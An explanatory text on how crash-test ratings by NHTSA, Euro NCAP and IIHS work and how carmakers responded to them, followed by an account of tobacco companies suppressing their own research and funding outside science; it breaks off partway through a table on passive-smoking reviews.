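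NHTSA runs its frontal test at 35 mph into a rigid barrier that covers the car's full width. A full-width crash stops the car more abruptly and so tests the belts and airbags harder, while an off-center crash is harder on the car's structure. NHTSA rates the result only from the dummies' sensors. It converts each reading into a chance of serious injury. Suppose the readings imply a 2% chance for the driver's head, 6% for the neck, 4% for the chest and 1% for the legs. The chance of at least one serious injury is

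1 − (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.96 × 0.99) = 12.4%.

NHTSA divides this by a benchmark of 15%, which gives 0.83. A result below 0.67 earns five stars, and one between 0.67 and 1 earns four. If the carmaker changed the seat belt so that the chest risk fell to 1%, the total would fall to 9.7% and the result to 0.65, which would raise the driver's side to five stars. NHTSA makes a similar calculation for the passenger and combines the frontal result with side and rollover results in an overall rating.

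Frontal crash ratings can't be used to compare cars of different weights. At the same speed, a 5,000-pound SUV hits the barrier with two-thirds more energy than a 3,000-pound car, so its test is harder. But if the two collided on the road, the driver of the lighter car would usually be in more danger. A five-star small car may therefore protect its driver less well than a four-star large one.

A carmaker with a bad rating can use the published measurements to redesign the car. The 1997 Pontiac Trans Sport minivan was among the worst performers in IIHS's frontal program. PropertyCasualty360 reports that the manufacturer used the results to improve a later minivan, the Chevrolet Uplander, which earned a good rating.

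### Who pays and who decides

| | US NCAP | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 1979 | 1997 | 1995 |
| Who pays | Federal government | Member governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups; carmakers for some tests of their own models | Insurers; carmakers for tests they request outside the schedule |
| Who decides on the tests | NHTSA, after public comment | Euro NCAP and its members, with technical advice from industry | IIHS |
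| Rating | One to five stars, with check marks for some driver-assistance features | Zero to five stars | Good, acceptable, marginal or poor |

Carmakers cannot stop any of these programs from publishing a bad result by withdrawing their money, but they can influence a government program through public comments and politics. NHTSA invites comments on test changes and answers them in writing, so carmakers can see and contest its reasons. IIHS can change a test without that procedure, which helps it move faster.

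Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959, at first to fund safety work by others. It became a research organization ten years later under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. More than 100 insurance companies now support it. According to IIHS's *Membership*, they sell 94% of private car liability insurance in the United States, and each contributes to the budget in proportion to its premiums. Every car insurer benefits from safer cars whether or not it contributes, so a single company has little reason to pay for the tests alone. Sharing the cost among nearly the whole industry largely solves this problem.

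Insurers gain from safer cars because they pay for injuries. If an insurer pays $30 million a year in injury claims and safer cars reduce those claims by 10%, it saves $3 million. The saving may not last, because rival insurers also have fewer claims and competition pushes premiums down, which passes much of the benefit to customers.

An insurer's financial interest in safety is also narrower than the public's. If a policy pays at most $50,000 for each person its holder injures, preventing a death saves that insurer no more than $50,000, whereas the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million. Car insurers also pay nothing toward the illnesses that diesel exhaust causes, so they had no financial reason to look for Volkswagen's cheating. They do pay for dented bumpers, and IIHS tested the damage from low-speed crashes until 2010. But its work goes beyond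 what saves insurers money, and includes research on how the shape of a vehicle's front affects a pedestrian's chance of survival.

Carmakers can leave claims out of their reports to NHTSA, as Honda did, but they can't edit the data that insurers hold. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, collects claims from companies that sell about 85% of US private car liability insurance. The records cover six kinds of insurance, including damage to the customer's own car, medical payments and injuries to others. They include the car's make and model, where the owner keeps it, and who drives it. HLDI can compare how often owners of two similar cars make injury claims, including for crashes too minor for the police to record.

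HLDI found that cars with electronic stability control, which helps a driver who is losing control, had 15% to 17% lower collision losses, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. The federal government later required it on all new cars. Another analysis, unwelcome to safety campaigners, found that state bans on handheld phone calls and texting did not reduce crashes. The claims in HLDI's database show what a crash cost but rarely why it happened, and cautious people may choose safer cars, so lower losses may partly reflect the drivers. Insurers can search the records, while the public mostly sees published summaries.

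### The launch of Euro NCAP

The founding members of Euro NCAP included the British, Swedish and Dutch governments, the international motoring federation FIA and The AA, a British motoring organization. They published the first results on February 4, 1997, for seven small cars. A car could then earn at most four stars for protecting adults inside it. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three, and the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Opel Corsa and Renault Clio earned two, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. The popular Rover 100 earned one.

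The Rover 100 was an updated version of a 1980 car. In the 40 mph off-center test, its engine compartment crumpled and the roof, front door and windshield pillar gave way (Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*). The car had a driver's airbag, but the dummy's head missed it and hit the pillar. Rover soon withdrew the car because the results put off so many buyers, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*.

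Carmakers called the tests unfair, claiming that no car could earn four stars and that they would have to build cars like battering rams to pass. Euro NCAP's frontal test was more demanding than the one European law was about to require. It ran at 40 mph instead of 35 mph, so a car had about 30% more energy to absorb.

Five months later, the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP (1997)). This showed that four stars were possible, but not that the ratings had made cars safer, because Volvo had put the S40 on sale before Euro NCAP published any results. According to the European Commission, other cars steadily reached that level from July 1997, and some of the companies that had opposed the program began to advertise their stars.

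Protection for people outside the car improved more slowly. None of the first seven cars scored more than two for pedestrian protection. Buyers have less reason to pay for a softer hood that might save a stranger than for features that protect themselves. Euro NCAP added pedestrian protection to its overall star rating in 2009, so a carmaker could no longer earn top marks by protecting only the occupants. The US program still had no such test when NHTSA reviewed the record in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). Between 2001 and 2021, annual deaths among car occupants fell from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51%, to 7,388. Larger vehicles, faster roads and phones may also have contributed to the rise in pedestrian deaths.

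### Whether ratings predict deaths

A dummy's injury readings are useful only if they correspond to what happens to people. NHTSA (1994) compared cars in real head-on collisions, adjusting for car weight and for driver age and sex. Drivers wearing seat belts were more likely to die in cars with poor NCAP scores.

Farmer's IIHS study *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) examined fatal two-vehicle crashes. When a vehicle rated good hit a similar vehicle rated poor head-on, the driver of the good vehicle had about 74% lower odds of dying. If the driver of the poor vehicle had a 50% chance of dying, the driver of the good one would have about a 21% chance. Comparing two drivers in the same collision removes much of the uncertainty about crash severity, but the estimate is rough, with confidence limits of 28% and 91%.

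Later studies covered more crashes and other tests. All the figures below come from IIHS research and compare drivers of good-rated vehicles with drivers of poor-rated ones.

| Test | Crashes studied | Lower risk of the driver's death |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap, original version | Head-on, with a similar vehicle | 46% |
| Small overlap, driver's side | All frontal crashes | 12% |
| Side, original version | Hits on the left side | 70% |

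The 46% estimate comes from 14 years of crash data and lies within Farmer's wide range. The percentages apply to different crashes, so they can't be used to rank the tests, but they show that a rating predicts best in crashes that resemble the test. Across all two-vehicle crashes, Farmer found that the odds of death for a driver in a good vehicle were 34% lower, a difference that chance could explain.

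Most of this evidence comes from the organizations that run the tests, so outside checks are valuable. *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) describes work at Virginia Commonwealth University that compared both American programs' ratings with death rates. The ratings generally matched the safety record of cars but not of trucks.

None of these studies shows how many deaths the ratings have prevented. Cars with good ratings tend to be newer, and may have better brakes or other features that the frontal test does not measure. Carmakers might have made some of the improvements anyway, in response to new laws or their own research. Still, about half of the vehicles in IIHS's first frontal tests in 1995 were rated marginal or poor, and virtually all have been rated good since the 2013 model year, which suggests that the tests influenced designs.

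### Strengthening only the driver's side

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. Carmakers had concentrated the parts that absorb a crash in the middle half of the front. When a car hits a tree or a pole with one front corner, the impact can miss those parts and push the wheel back toward the driver's feet.

IIHS therefore introduced the small overlap test, in which only 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. It first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, whose makers might be expected to lead on safety. According to Claims Journal (2012), the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, the Infiniti G acceptable, four others marginal, and the Audi A4, Mercedes-Benz C-Class and two Lexus models poor.

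Carmakers improved their structures and airbags, and most vehicles soon earned good ratings. To check whether passengers had also benefited, IIHS ran the same test in 2016 on the passenger side of small SUVs that already had good driver-side ratings. Only the design shared by the Hyundai Tucson and Kia Sportage earned a good result, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Some companies had strengthened the side that IIHS tested and done much less for the other.

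This differs from Volkswagen's cheating, because the stronger driver's side protected drivers in real crashes, and the companies broke no law. Starting with the driver's side was arguably reasonable, since every moving car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But a buyer who saw a good rating had no way to know that it applied only to the driver's seat.

In 2017 IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings for small overlap crashes. The midsize cars it tested that year had no serious structural weakness on that side, and the most urgent remaining problem was belts and airbags that did not protect the passenger's head well enough. Most vehicles now earn good ratings on both sides, and since 2024 IIHS has combined the driver-side and passenger-side ratings into one.

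### Raising the standard, and falling behind

A test that every car passes no longer helps buyers choose or gives carmakers a reason to improve, so IIHS usually replaces it with a harder one. Only about one in five vehicles earned a good rating in its original side test in 2003, but nearly all eventually did. In 2021 IIHS introduced a new version, in which the barrier weighs 4,200 pounds instead of 3,300 and hits the car at 37 mph instead of 31, so the crash involves 82% more energy.

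IIHS added the rear-seat dummy to its moderate overlap test for a similar reason. Carmakers had improved protection more in the front seats than in the back, where the test had used no dummy. IIHS ended its roof strength test in 2022 because nearly every vehicle was rated good and an updated federal standard now required about the same strength.

These changes can take a long time. Virtually every vehicle was rated good in the original moderate overlap test by 2013, but IIHS did not introduce the harder version until 2022. There is a case for waiting, because carmakers need years to redesign a car, and a test that changed every year would give them no fixed target.

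The US government program has lagged further, and its last major upgrade applied to 2011 models. The moving barrier in one of its side tests still resembles the front of a 1970s car, so it hits lower than many modern SUVs would. An IIHS study of seat-belted people seriously injured in frontal crashes found that only 6% had been in full-width crashes like NCAP's (Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes*). That is partly a success, since cars now protect people well in those crashes, but it also means there is less to learn from the frontal test. The National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* called the star rating "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers earn four or five stars.

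In late 2024 NHTSA announced a test of how badly a car injures a pedestrian. It also announced pass-or-fail tests of four driver-assistance features: automatic braking for pedestrians, steering that keeps a car in its lane, a warning about vehicles in the blind spot, and a system that intervenes if the driver moves toward a vehicle there. It planned to start with 2026 models. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. In September NHTSA agreed to postpone the changes to the 2027 model year, according to its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025).

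The carmakers' complaint was reasonable because NHTSA had not published its procedure for the pedestrian test, so they could not be sure that their own tests would count. But the agency acknowledged that a rating program can introduce a test before most cars can pass it. In 2011 only about 6% of vehicles had a forward collision warning that met NHTSA's requirements, and by 2023 about 92% did. Buyers' interest in NHTSA's check marks may have helped, though carmakers were also responding to IIHS ratings and to a voluntary commitment to install automatic braking.

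In the meantime, NHTSA offered credit to 2026 models that passed the driver-assistance tests. By early May 2026, the Tesla Model Y was the first to pass all four tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The Next Web (2026) noted that similar features were already common on ordinary cars, and that the tests did not cover Tesla's more ambitious Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems.

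Euro NCAP made a broader change in January 2026, when it began scoring four stages of a crash: safe driving, avoiding the collision, protecting people during it, and helping rescuers afterward. In the first stage, it rewards cars with physical controls for functions such as wipers and turn signals, because drivers have to look away from the road to use a touchscreen. It also checks whether electric door handles still work after a crash. Euro NCAP plans to revise its tests every three years. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has asked NHTSA to review its plan on the same cycle, so carmakers do not oppose regular updates in principle.

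### Test results that carmakers supply

Testing every version of every car would be slow and expensive, so the programs accept some results from manufacturers. Ratings were supposed to avoid this reliance on manufacturers, and each program deals with the problem differently.

IIHS decides which of a company's own test results to accept partly based on the company's record. Under IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), a company that redesigns a model IIHS has already rated can submit its own results for most crash tests. If an established company introduces a completely new model, IIHS runs the driver-side small overlap test itself. A company with no record at IIHS can submit only a passenger-side small overlap test, and only if the car has already earned a good driver-side rating in an IIHS-run test. IIHS does not accept company results for headlights or for the updated moderate overlap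 test, which includes the rear-seat dummy.

A company that runs its own crash test must send IIHS video, photographs, measurements of the damage and the dummies' sensor readings. IIHS engineers check this material before they publish a rating. These checks should expose a false score or a badly run test, but the company chooses which car to test, and the car only has to be representative of those it will sell. After it settles the rating, IIHS destroys the detailed data and keeps only summary figures. This confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but outsiders cannot later check the rating against the original measurements.

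Repeating a company's test can catch what reviewing its data would miss. Fiat Chrysler submitted its own small overlap test of the 2019 Jeep Wrangler, in which the vehicle stayed upright. When IIHS ran the test, the Wrangler tipped onto its side. The company suspected that the way IIHS had attached the vehicle to the machinery that pulled it had caused the tip. IIHS repeated the test with a different attachment method, and the Wrangler tipped over again. The 2026 model stayed upright, according to IIHS's *News releases*.

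NHTSA crash-tests cars itself for its star ratings and chose 38 models from 2026. For driver-assistance features, it gives credit when a company attests that a model passes, then checks a sample, for which it chose ten 2026 models. If companies made such claims for 200 models, a false claim would have about a 5% chance of being tested that year. The company would also risk prosecution for knowingly misleading a federal agency, which may be a stronger deterrent than the small chance of a test.

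The new tests are hard to pass for a feature that works only most of the time. For the blind spot warning, NHTSA will test each of 20 conditions once and allow no failures. Several carmakers had preferred seven attempts at each condition, with five successes needed to pass. A warning that worked 90% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing all 20 conditions under NHTSA's rule and about a 59% chance under the carmakers' rule.

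Euro NCAP uses sampling to check and correct carmakers' figures. In its pedestrian tests, a laboratory fires a dummy head at points on the front of a car. The carmaker predicts the score at every point on a grid, and Euro NCAP tests some of those points at random. If the carmaker predicted a total of 8 for the tested points and they scored 7.2, Euro NCAP multiplies the carmaker's whole prediction by 0.9. A carmaker therefore gains nothing on average by exaggerating evenly, and it doesn't know which points the laboratory will choose.

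### Safeguards in cars that partly drive themselves

Some cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on highways while the driver remains responsible. Drivers may stop paying attention, a risk that conventional crash tests do not measure. In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards against driver inattention in these cars. It considered whether the system monitored the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated, what the car did if the driver did not respond, and whether the system would work with the driver's seat belt unfastened.

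Of the 14 systems it rated, 11 were poor, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. General Motors' Super Cruise and one Nissan system were marginal. One Lexus system was acceptable, and none of the 14 was good.

These ratings rest on weaker evidence than the crash ratings. IIHS based them on attention research and expert judgment because it did not yet have crash records showing that cars with better safeguards killed fewer people. Companies can also change the software quickly. Tesla added stronger warnings to Autopilot in a December 2023 recall, after IIHS had finished testing it, so the published rating described an older version. IIHS has not made the safeguards part of its routine program. Its list of currently rated features includes headlights, seat belt reminders and automatic braking, but not the safeguards. Its tougher criteria for the 2026 awards concentrate on avoiding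 crashes and protecting people in the back seat, and 63 vehicles had met those criteria by March 2026.

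## Tobacco companies' unpublished research on addiction and disease

Outside scientists can buy cigarettes, just as crash testers can buy cars, and by the early 1950s their studies had linked smoking with lung cancer. The cigarette companies also did their own research and kept much of it private. These companies included R.J. Reynolds, which made Camel; Philip Morris, which made Marlboro; and Brown & Williamson, a subsidiary of British American Tobacco.

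The table compares what company staff wrote or found with what the industry told the public afterward. The public statements up to 1965 come from *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, part of Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 ruling against the companies. The Tobacco Institute was the industry's lobbying organization.

| In private | In public |
|---|---|
| February 1953: Claude Teague, a Reynolds chemist, reviewed published research and reported that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. | January 1954: In newspaper advertisements, the companies promised to support disinterested research and reveal the results. |
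| 1956: Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, found hydrocarbons in Camel smoke, some of which could cause cancer, and urged the company to remove them. | July 1957: The industry's research committee claimed that scientists had "generally concluded" that one such hydrocarbon, benzpyrene, could not cause cancer in smokers. |
| 1962: Rodgman called the evidence that smoking was a health hazard "overwhelming". | December 1965: The Tobacco Institute called it an "open question" whether smoking causes disease. |
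| July 1963: Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that "nicotine is addictive". | May 1988: When the US Surgeon General reached the same conclusion, the Tobacco Institute replied that it contradicted common sense. |
| December 1969: A Reynolds scientist told an outsider that cigarette smoke had given the company's rats emphysema. | 1970: A Tobacco Institute advertisement claimed that the question about smoking and health was "still a question". |
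| 1982–83: Philip Morris scientists showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. | April 1994: The heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. |

These documents record the views of individual employees, who did not speak for their companies. Teague had only summarized published studies. On lung cancer, the industry was mostly denying what outside scientists had already published, but it knew things about addiction that outsiders did not.

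Yeaman wrote his memo while a committee was preparing the Surgeon General's first report on smoking. British American Tobacco had paid a laboratory in Geneva to study nicotine, and Yeaman suggested that Brown & Williamson admit the hazards of smoking and lead the research into them. The company did neither, and it did not give the committee the Geneva reports. In 1964 the committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but called smoking a habit, not an addiction. The Geneva reports might not have changed its mind, because experts then mainly used the word "addiction" for drugs that intoxicate people.

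The seven executives testified under oath to Representative Henry Waxman's subcommittee on April 14, 1994. Because each described a belief, a perjury conviction would have required proof that he privately thought otherwise. The Justice Department investigated but charged none of them.

### The Reynolds Mouse House

In the late 1960s, Reynolds scientists exposed mice, rats and rabbits to cigarette smoke in a laboratory in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, that became known as the Mouse House. Joseph Bumgarner joined them in 1967 to find out whether smoking caused emphysema, a disease that destroys the walls of the lungs' air sacs, and which parts of the smoke were responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996) reports that the animals inhaled smoke through tubes in their noses or throats. Internal documents describe one animal with "diffuse, marked emphysema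 throughout the lungs".

The result was not a complete secret. Bergman and Zill's *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry* reproduces a December 1969 memo whose writer had met a Reynolds scientist at an industry research meeting. The scientist told him that rats had developed emphysema after receiving the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes.

In March 1970, Reynolds ordered Bumgarner and 25 colleagues to hand their notebooks to its legal department, then fired them. Managers told them only that the company was changing direction. Bumgarner testified in a lawsuit 26 years later that he strongly suspected the company feared a subpoena for the research. A month before the firings, *The New York Times* had reported on its front page that 12 of 86 dogs taught to smoke had developed lung cancer. *Mother Jones* describes panic among the industry's defenders.

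Reynolds's lawyer replied that most of the laboratory's work had served the company's other businesses. Reynolds had since sold one of these and dropped a planned acquisition, so it needed the laboratory less. He added that the emphysema work had produced no major breakthrough and that other researchers had done similar studies. These business changes could explain why Reynolds closed the laboratory, but they don't explain as well why the lawyers wanted the notebooks. Reynolds may also have been under pressure from its competitors. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, the head of research at Philip Morris, had written of a "gentlemans agreement" among the companies and complained that some were increasing the biological research in their own laboratories.

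Other researchers pursued the question, but Reynolds could have published its answer sooner. The Harvard Crimson's *Smoking Linked to Emphysema in Lab* (1977) reported that Harvard researchers had produced emphysema in rats with tobacco smoke, more than seven years after the Mouse House closed.

### Nicotine and rats at Philip Morris

Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help develop a safer cigarette. Nicotine raises blood pressure, so the company's chemists were altering the molecule slightly to find a version that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. DeNoble's job was to test several hundred of these versions on rats. He later stated under oath, in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D.*, that staff brought the animals in at night or in the early morning, and that for about two years his managers forbade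 him to discuss the details of the work with other scientists at the company.

To compare the new molecules with nicotine, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele needed a reliable way to measure nicotine's effect. They placed a tube in a rat's vein and put the rat in a chamber with two levers, only one of which sent a dose of nicotine into the vein. If a rat learns to press the working lever and keeps pressing it, the drug is a reinforcer, meaning the animal will work to get it. Earlier researchers had used food to encourage rats to take nicotine, which made it hard to tell whether the rats wanted the nicotine or the food. DeNoble and Mele got the rats to press without food by delivering the dose in 3 to 4 seconds instead of the usual 11 to 13.

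The rats pressed for nicotine, and pressed more often when each press delivered a smaller dose. The researchers then gave them mecamylamine, a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and the rats stopped taking nicotine. Rats that received hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects only outside the brain, kept pressing, so they were working for nicotine's effects on the brain. The experiment used only 18 rats, but it needed fewer than a study comparing separate groups because the researchers could compare each rat's behavior under different conditions.

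The experiment did not prove that nicotine is addictive. DeNoble reported that it was a weak reinforcer, because rats worked less hard for it than for cocaine. But alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats, so this result is not very reassuring. He and Mele also found that rats developed a tolerance to nicotine and needed higher doses for the same effect. But the rats' behavior did not change when the nicotine stopped, which suggested that they were not physically dependent on it. A manager called this finding "most important for PM and the industry", and DeNoble testified that the study behind it was the only one of his the company encouraged him to publish.

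They also discovered that acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect. Doses too small to be rewarding to rats on their own became rewarding when combined. Executives asked which ratio was most rewarding, and preliminary results suggested equal amounts. DeNoble knew of no case in which the company used the finding in a cigarette.

When DeNoble presented his work in New York in late 1982, a senior Philip Morris executive asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry on "rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". The company let DeNoble submit the lever-pressing paper to the journal *Psychopharmacology* in January 1983. The journal's reviewers accepted it to appear that September, but in July his managers told him to withdraw it. They also stopped him from presenting the results at a conference. Lawyers had spent about six months copying the laboratory's files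 because the industry expected lawsuits.

That autumn, managers considered moving the acetaldehyde work to Switzerland or a university, or firing the researchers and rehiring them as contractors. In November the company's president and a senior lawyer, Fred Newman, watched the rats. The president asked whether the result meant nicotine was addictive, and Newman told DeNoble not to answer. On April 5, 1984, a manager ordered DeNoble to stop all experiments and kill the animals. DeNoble testified that the reason given was that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

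DeNoble was recalling events from about 20 years earlier, but the laboratory's 1983 report, the manager's memo and letters from company lawyers support parts of his account. Philip Morris has said it kept the research private because it was proprietary. Companies often delay papers to protect a patent or a new product, but the lever-pressing paper revealed neither.

### Lawyers, foreign laboratories and contracts

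American courts let a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks legal advice, as well as material its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. An ordinary laboratory report is not protected, but if a lawyer commissions a study and receives the results, the company can claim that the study is. The other side must then challenge the claim without having read the report.

Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* found that law firms working for several cigarette companies paid for research directly and chose the projects. Some of the studies examined how stress, genes or low-protein diets affect health, which drew attention away from smoking. At Brown & Williamson, the legal department controlled who received internal scientific reports and screened reports from affiliated companies. According to SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*, the law firm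 Shook, Hardy & Bacon prepared an analysis of DeNoble and Mele's studies for Philip Morris.

Research done abroad was harder, though not impossible, for American plaintiffs to obtain. In 1986 J.K. Wells, Brown & Williamson's corporate counsel, advised that British American Tobacco should stop producing information in "Canada, Germany, Brazil and other places" that would help plaintiffs. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, in 1970. Scientists there found that the smoke drifting from a cigarette's lit end was more toxic than the smoke that smokers inhale, and the company published little of this work.

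Secrecy agreements kept former employees from publishing their research. DeNoble's never expired, and when he asked Philip Morris in 1985 for permission to publish, it refused. The next year, he and Mele presented their tolerance results at a conference anyway, and a company lawyer wrote to warn each of them that they had broken the agreement. The journal did not publish the lever-pressing paper until 2006, but scientists in Toronto had published a similar result in 1989, so the secrecy delayed this finding by about six years.

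### How the files became public

In early 1994 investigators from the FDA and Waxman's staff contacted DeNoble. Philip Morris released him and Mele from their agreements, and they testified to Waxman's subcommittee on April 28, two weeks after the executives did.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had meanwhile copied thousands of pages of the company's files. In May 1994 *The New York Times* reported on some of them, and an anonymous sender mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The university put the set, which included Yeaman's memo, online in 1995 after Brown & Williamson failed to get it back through the courts.

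State governments were also suing the companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, which let their lawyers demand documents. Minnesota's lawyers persuaded a judge to release tens of thousands that the companies had called privileged, because courts don't protect legal communications that a client uses to further a fraud. Under the 1998 settlement with 46 states, the companies released millions more, which UCSF now keeps in a searchable archive.

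### The 2006 judgment

The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law written to fight organized crime that also covers repeated fraud by an organized group. Kessler began hearing the case without a jury in September 2004. Before the trial, she found that 11 Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

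The tobacco companies argued in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (Philip Morris USA, 2005) that the government had not met RICO's requirements. They denied conspiring and defended their statements as honest opinions about unsettled science or as protected speech. They also claimed that the 1998 settlement had changed their conduct, so the court had no future fraud to prevent.

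Kessler rejected most of this in a 1,683-page opinion. She ruled that all 148 communications on the government's list had furthered a scheme to defraud, and that the companies had suppressed research and destroyed documents. The main evidence against the claim of honest opinion was the companies' own files, which showed that their scientists and lawyers had privately accepted what the companies publicly denied. She also found that the companies were likely to commit fraud again. But the government failed to prove that they had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

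An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not claim the companies' past profits, because the law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar", and keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*). The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), but returned four issues to her and dismissed the industry's trade organizations from the case.

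Smokers' families still sue over the concealment, and the companies now argue that smokers knew the risks. A jury awarded one family $40.58 million in March 2025 after hearing that defense (CVN, *Amaral v. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds*, 2025).

### Good science that the companies controlled

The experiments were often sound. DeNoble and Mele used the same basic method as the government's drug abuse institute to test for abuse potential. A journal's reviewers accepted their paper, and other scientists later confirmed the main result. The Harvard study also supported the Reynolds work on emphysema. So the most obvious failure was in publishing, which the companies controlled.

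A right to publish would have helped DeNoble but would not have been enough, because Philip Morris also decided which questions he could study and could close his laboratory before he had answered them. If he could have published only the study the company liked, readers would have learned that rats show no withdrawal from nicotine, but not that they work to get it.

A duty to publish could also have discouraged the research. Philip Morris might never have hired DeNoble if it had expected his results to reach the lawyers suing it. Polinsky and Shavell modeled this trade-off between testing and disclosure. Wells reasoned similarly when he advised Brown & Williamson's parent company to stop producing the information.

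Congress partly addressed the secrecy of tobacco companies' research in 2009, when it gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Companies must now send the agency their new documents on the health and behavioral effects of their products, and the FDA can order them to test what is in the smoke. But the law lets companies keep trade secrets from the public, so outsiders still depend on the FDA to judge much of what the companies submit.

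## Outside science paid for by tobacco companies

The cigarette companies kept much of their own laboratory work secret but advertised their funding of outside scientists. They began this funding after a run of bad publicity. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published the article "Cancer by the Carton", and the next year doctors in New York reported that painting mice with cigarette tar gave them tumors. In December 1953 the heads of six tobacco companies, working with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, agreed on a strategy that *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes as fighting science with science.

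On January 4, 1954, a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" ran in more than 400 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million people. Its 14 sponsors included associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners as well as cigarette companies. They acknowledged the professional standing of the doctors whose research linked smoking to lung cancer, but claimed that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" (*Jan. 4, 1954*). They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would run the committee, and a board of disinterested scientists would advise it. The sponsors did not promise the board control of the money.

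### The Council for Tobacco Research

Hill & Knowlton ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee from the floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. Clarence Cook Little, a prominent geneticist, became the committee's scientific director. It changed its name to the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the Surgeon General's report (CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*), and closed under the 1998 settlement.

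Scientists could get money from the council in two ways. In the ordinary program, a scientific advisory board of respected researchers judged grant applications. The companies had picked the board, and none of its original members was known to believe that cigarettes caused disease. The other route, called "special projects", bypassed the board. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions for these projects, and helped to design them and spread the results. Bero reports that the council spent at least $14.6 million on special projects between 1972 and 1991. Estimates of its total grants generally exceed $200 million, so the known special projects made up about 7% or less of its spending.

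In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that the council had begun as a public relations effort and that its research also met a legal responsibility. He also wanted it to provide quick answers to antismoking groups. The special projects helped the industry find scientists who might testify for it in court or before legislators.

Most of the research did not address the question in the advertisement. Little testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that it caused cancer. He also thought scientists could learn nothing about people from animal experiments. The committee paid for no studies of disease rates among smokers. In a 1989 survey, only about one in six of the council's grant holders said their research had anything to do with smoking and health. The others may have done good biology, but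 the industry could still tell smokers it was spending millions to find the truth.

Three of the companies founded a similar body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, in 1988, as evidence against secondhand smoke mounted. Between 1989 and 1993, it spent $11.2 million on projects that outside scientists had reviewed and $4.0 million on projects that tobacco executives had approved. About 70% of the reviewed projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned secondhand smoke. Most of the executives' projects measured how much smoke people breathed in, not whether it made them ill. Congressional investigators found altered and fabricated data in one study the center had funded, which the industry's supporters cited against smoking restrictions.

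Respected advisers could also publicly contradict their sponsors. Australian cigarette companies set up a research foundation in 1970. In 1988 its entire scientific advisory committee said in a letter to the *Medical Journal of Australia* that smoking caused disease, according to Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work. The foundation closed in 1994.

### 106 reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined whether review articles on passive smoking reached different conclusions when their authors had ties to the tobacco industry. They searched two medical databases and a collection of conference proceedings, and found 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors judged each review's quality without knowing who had written it or what the study's hypotheses were. The assessors and one of the researchers then classified each review's conclusion.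 Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

| | Authors with industry ties | Other authors |
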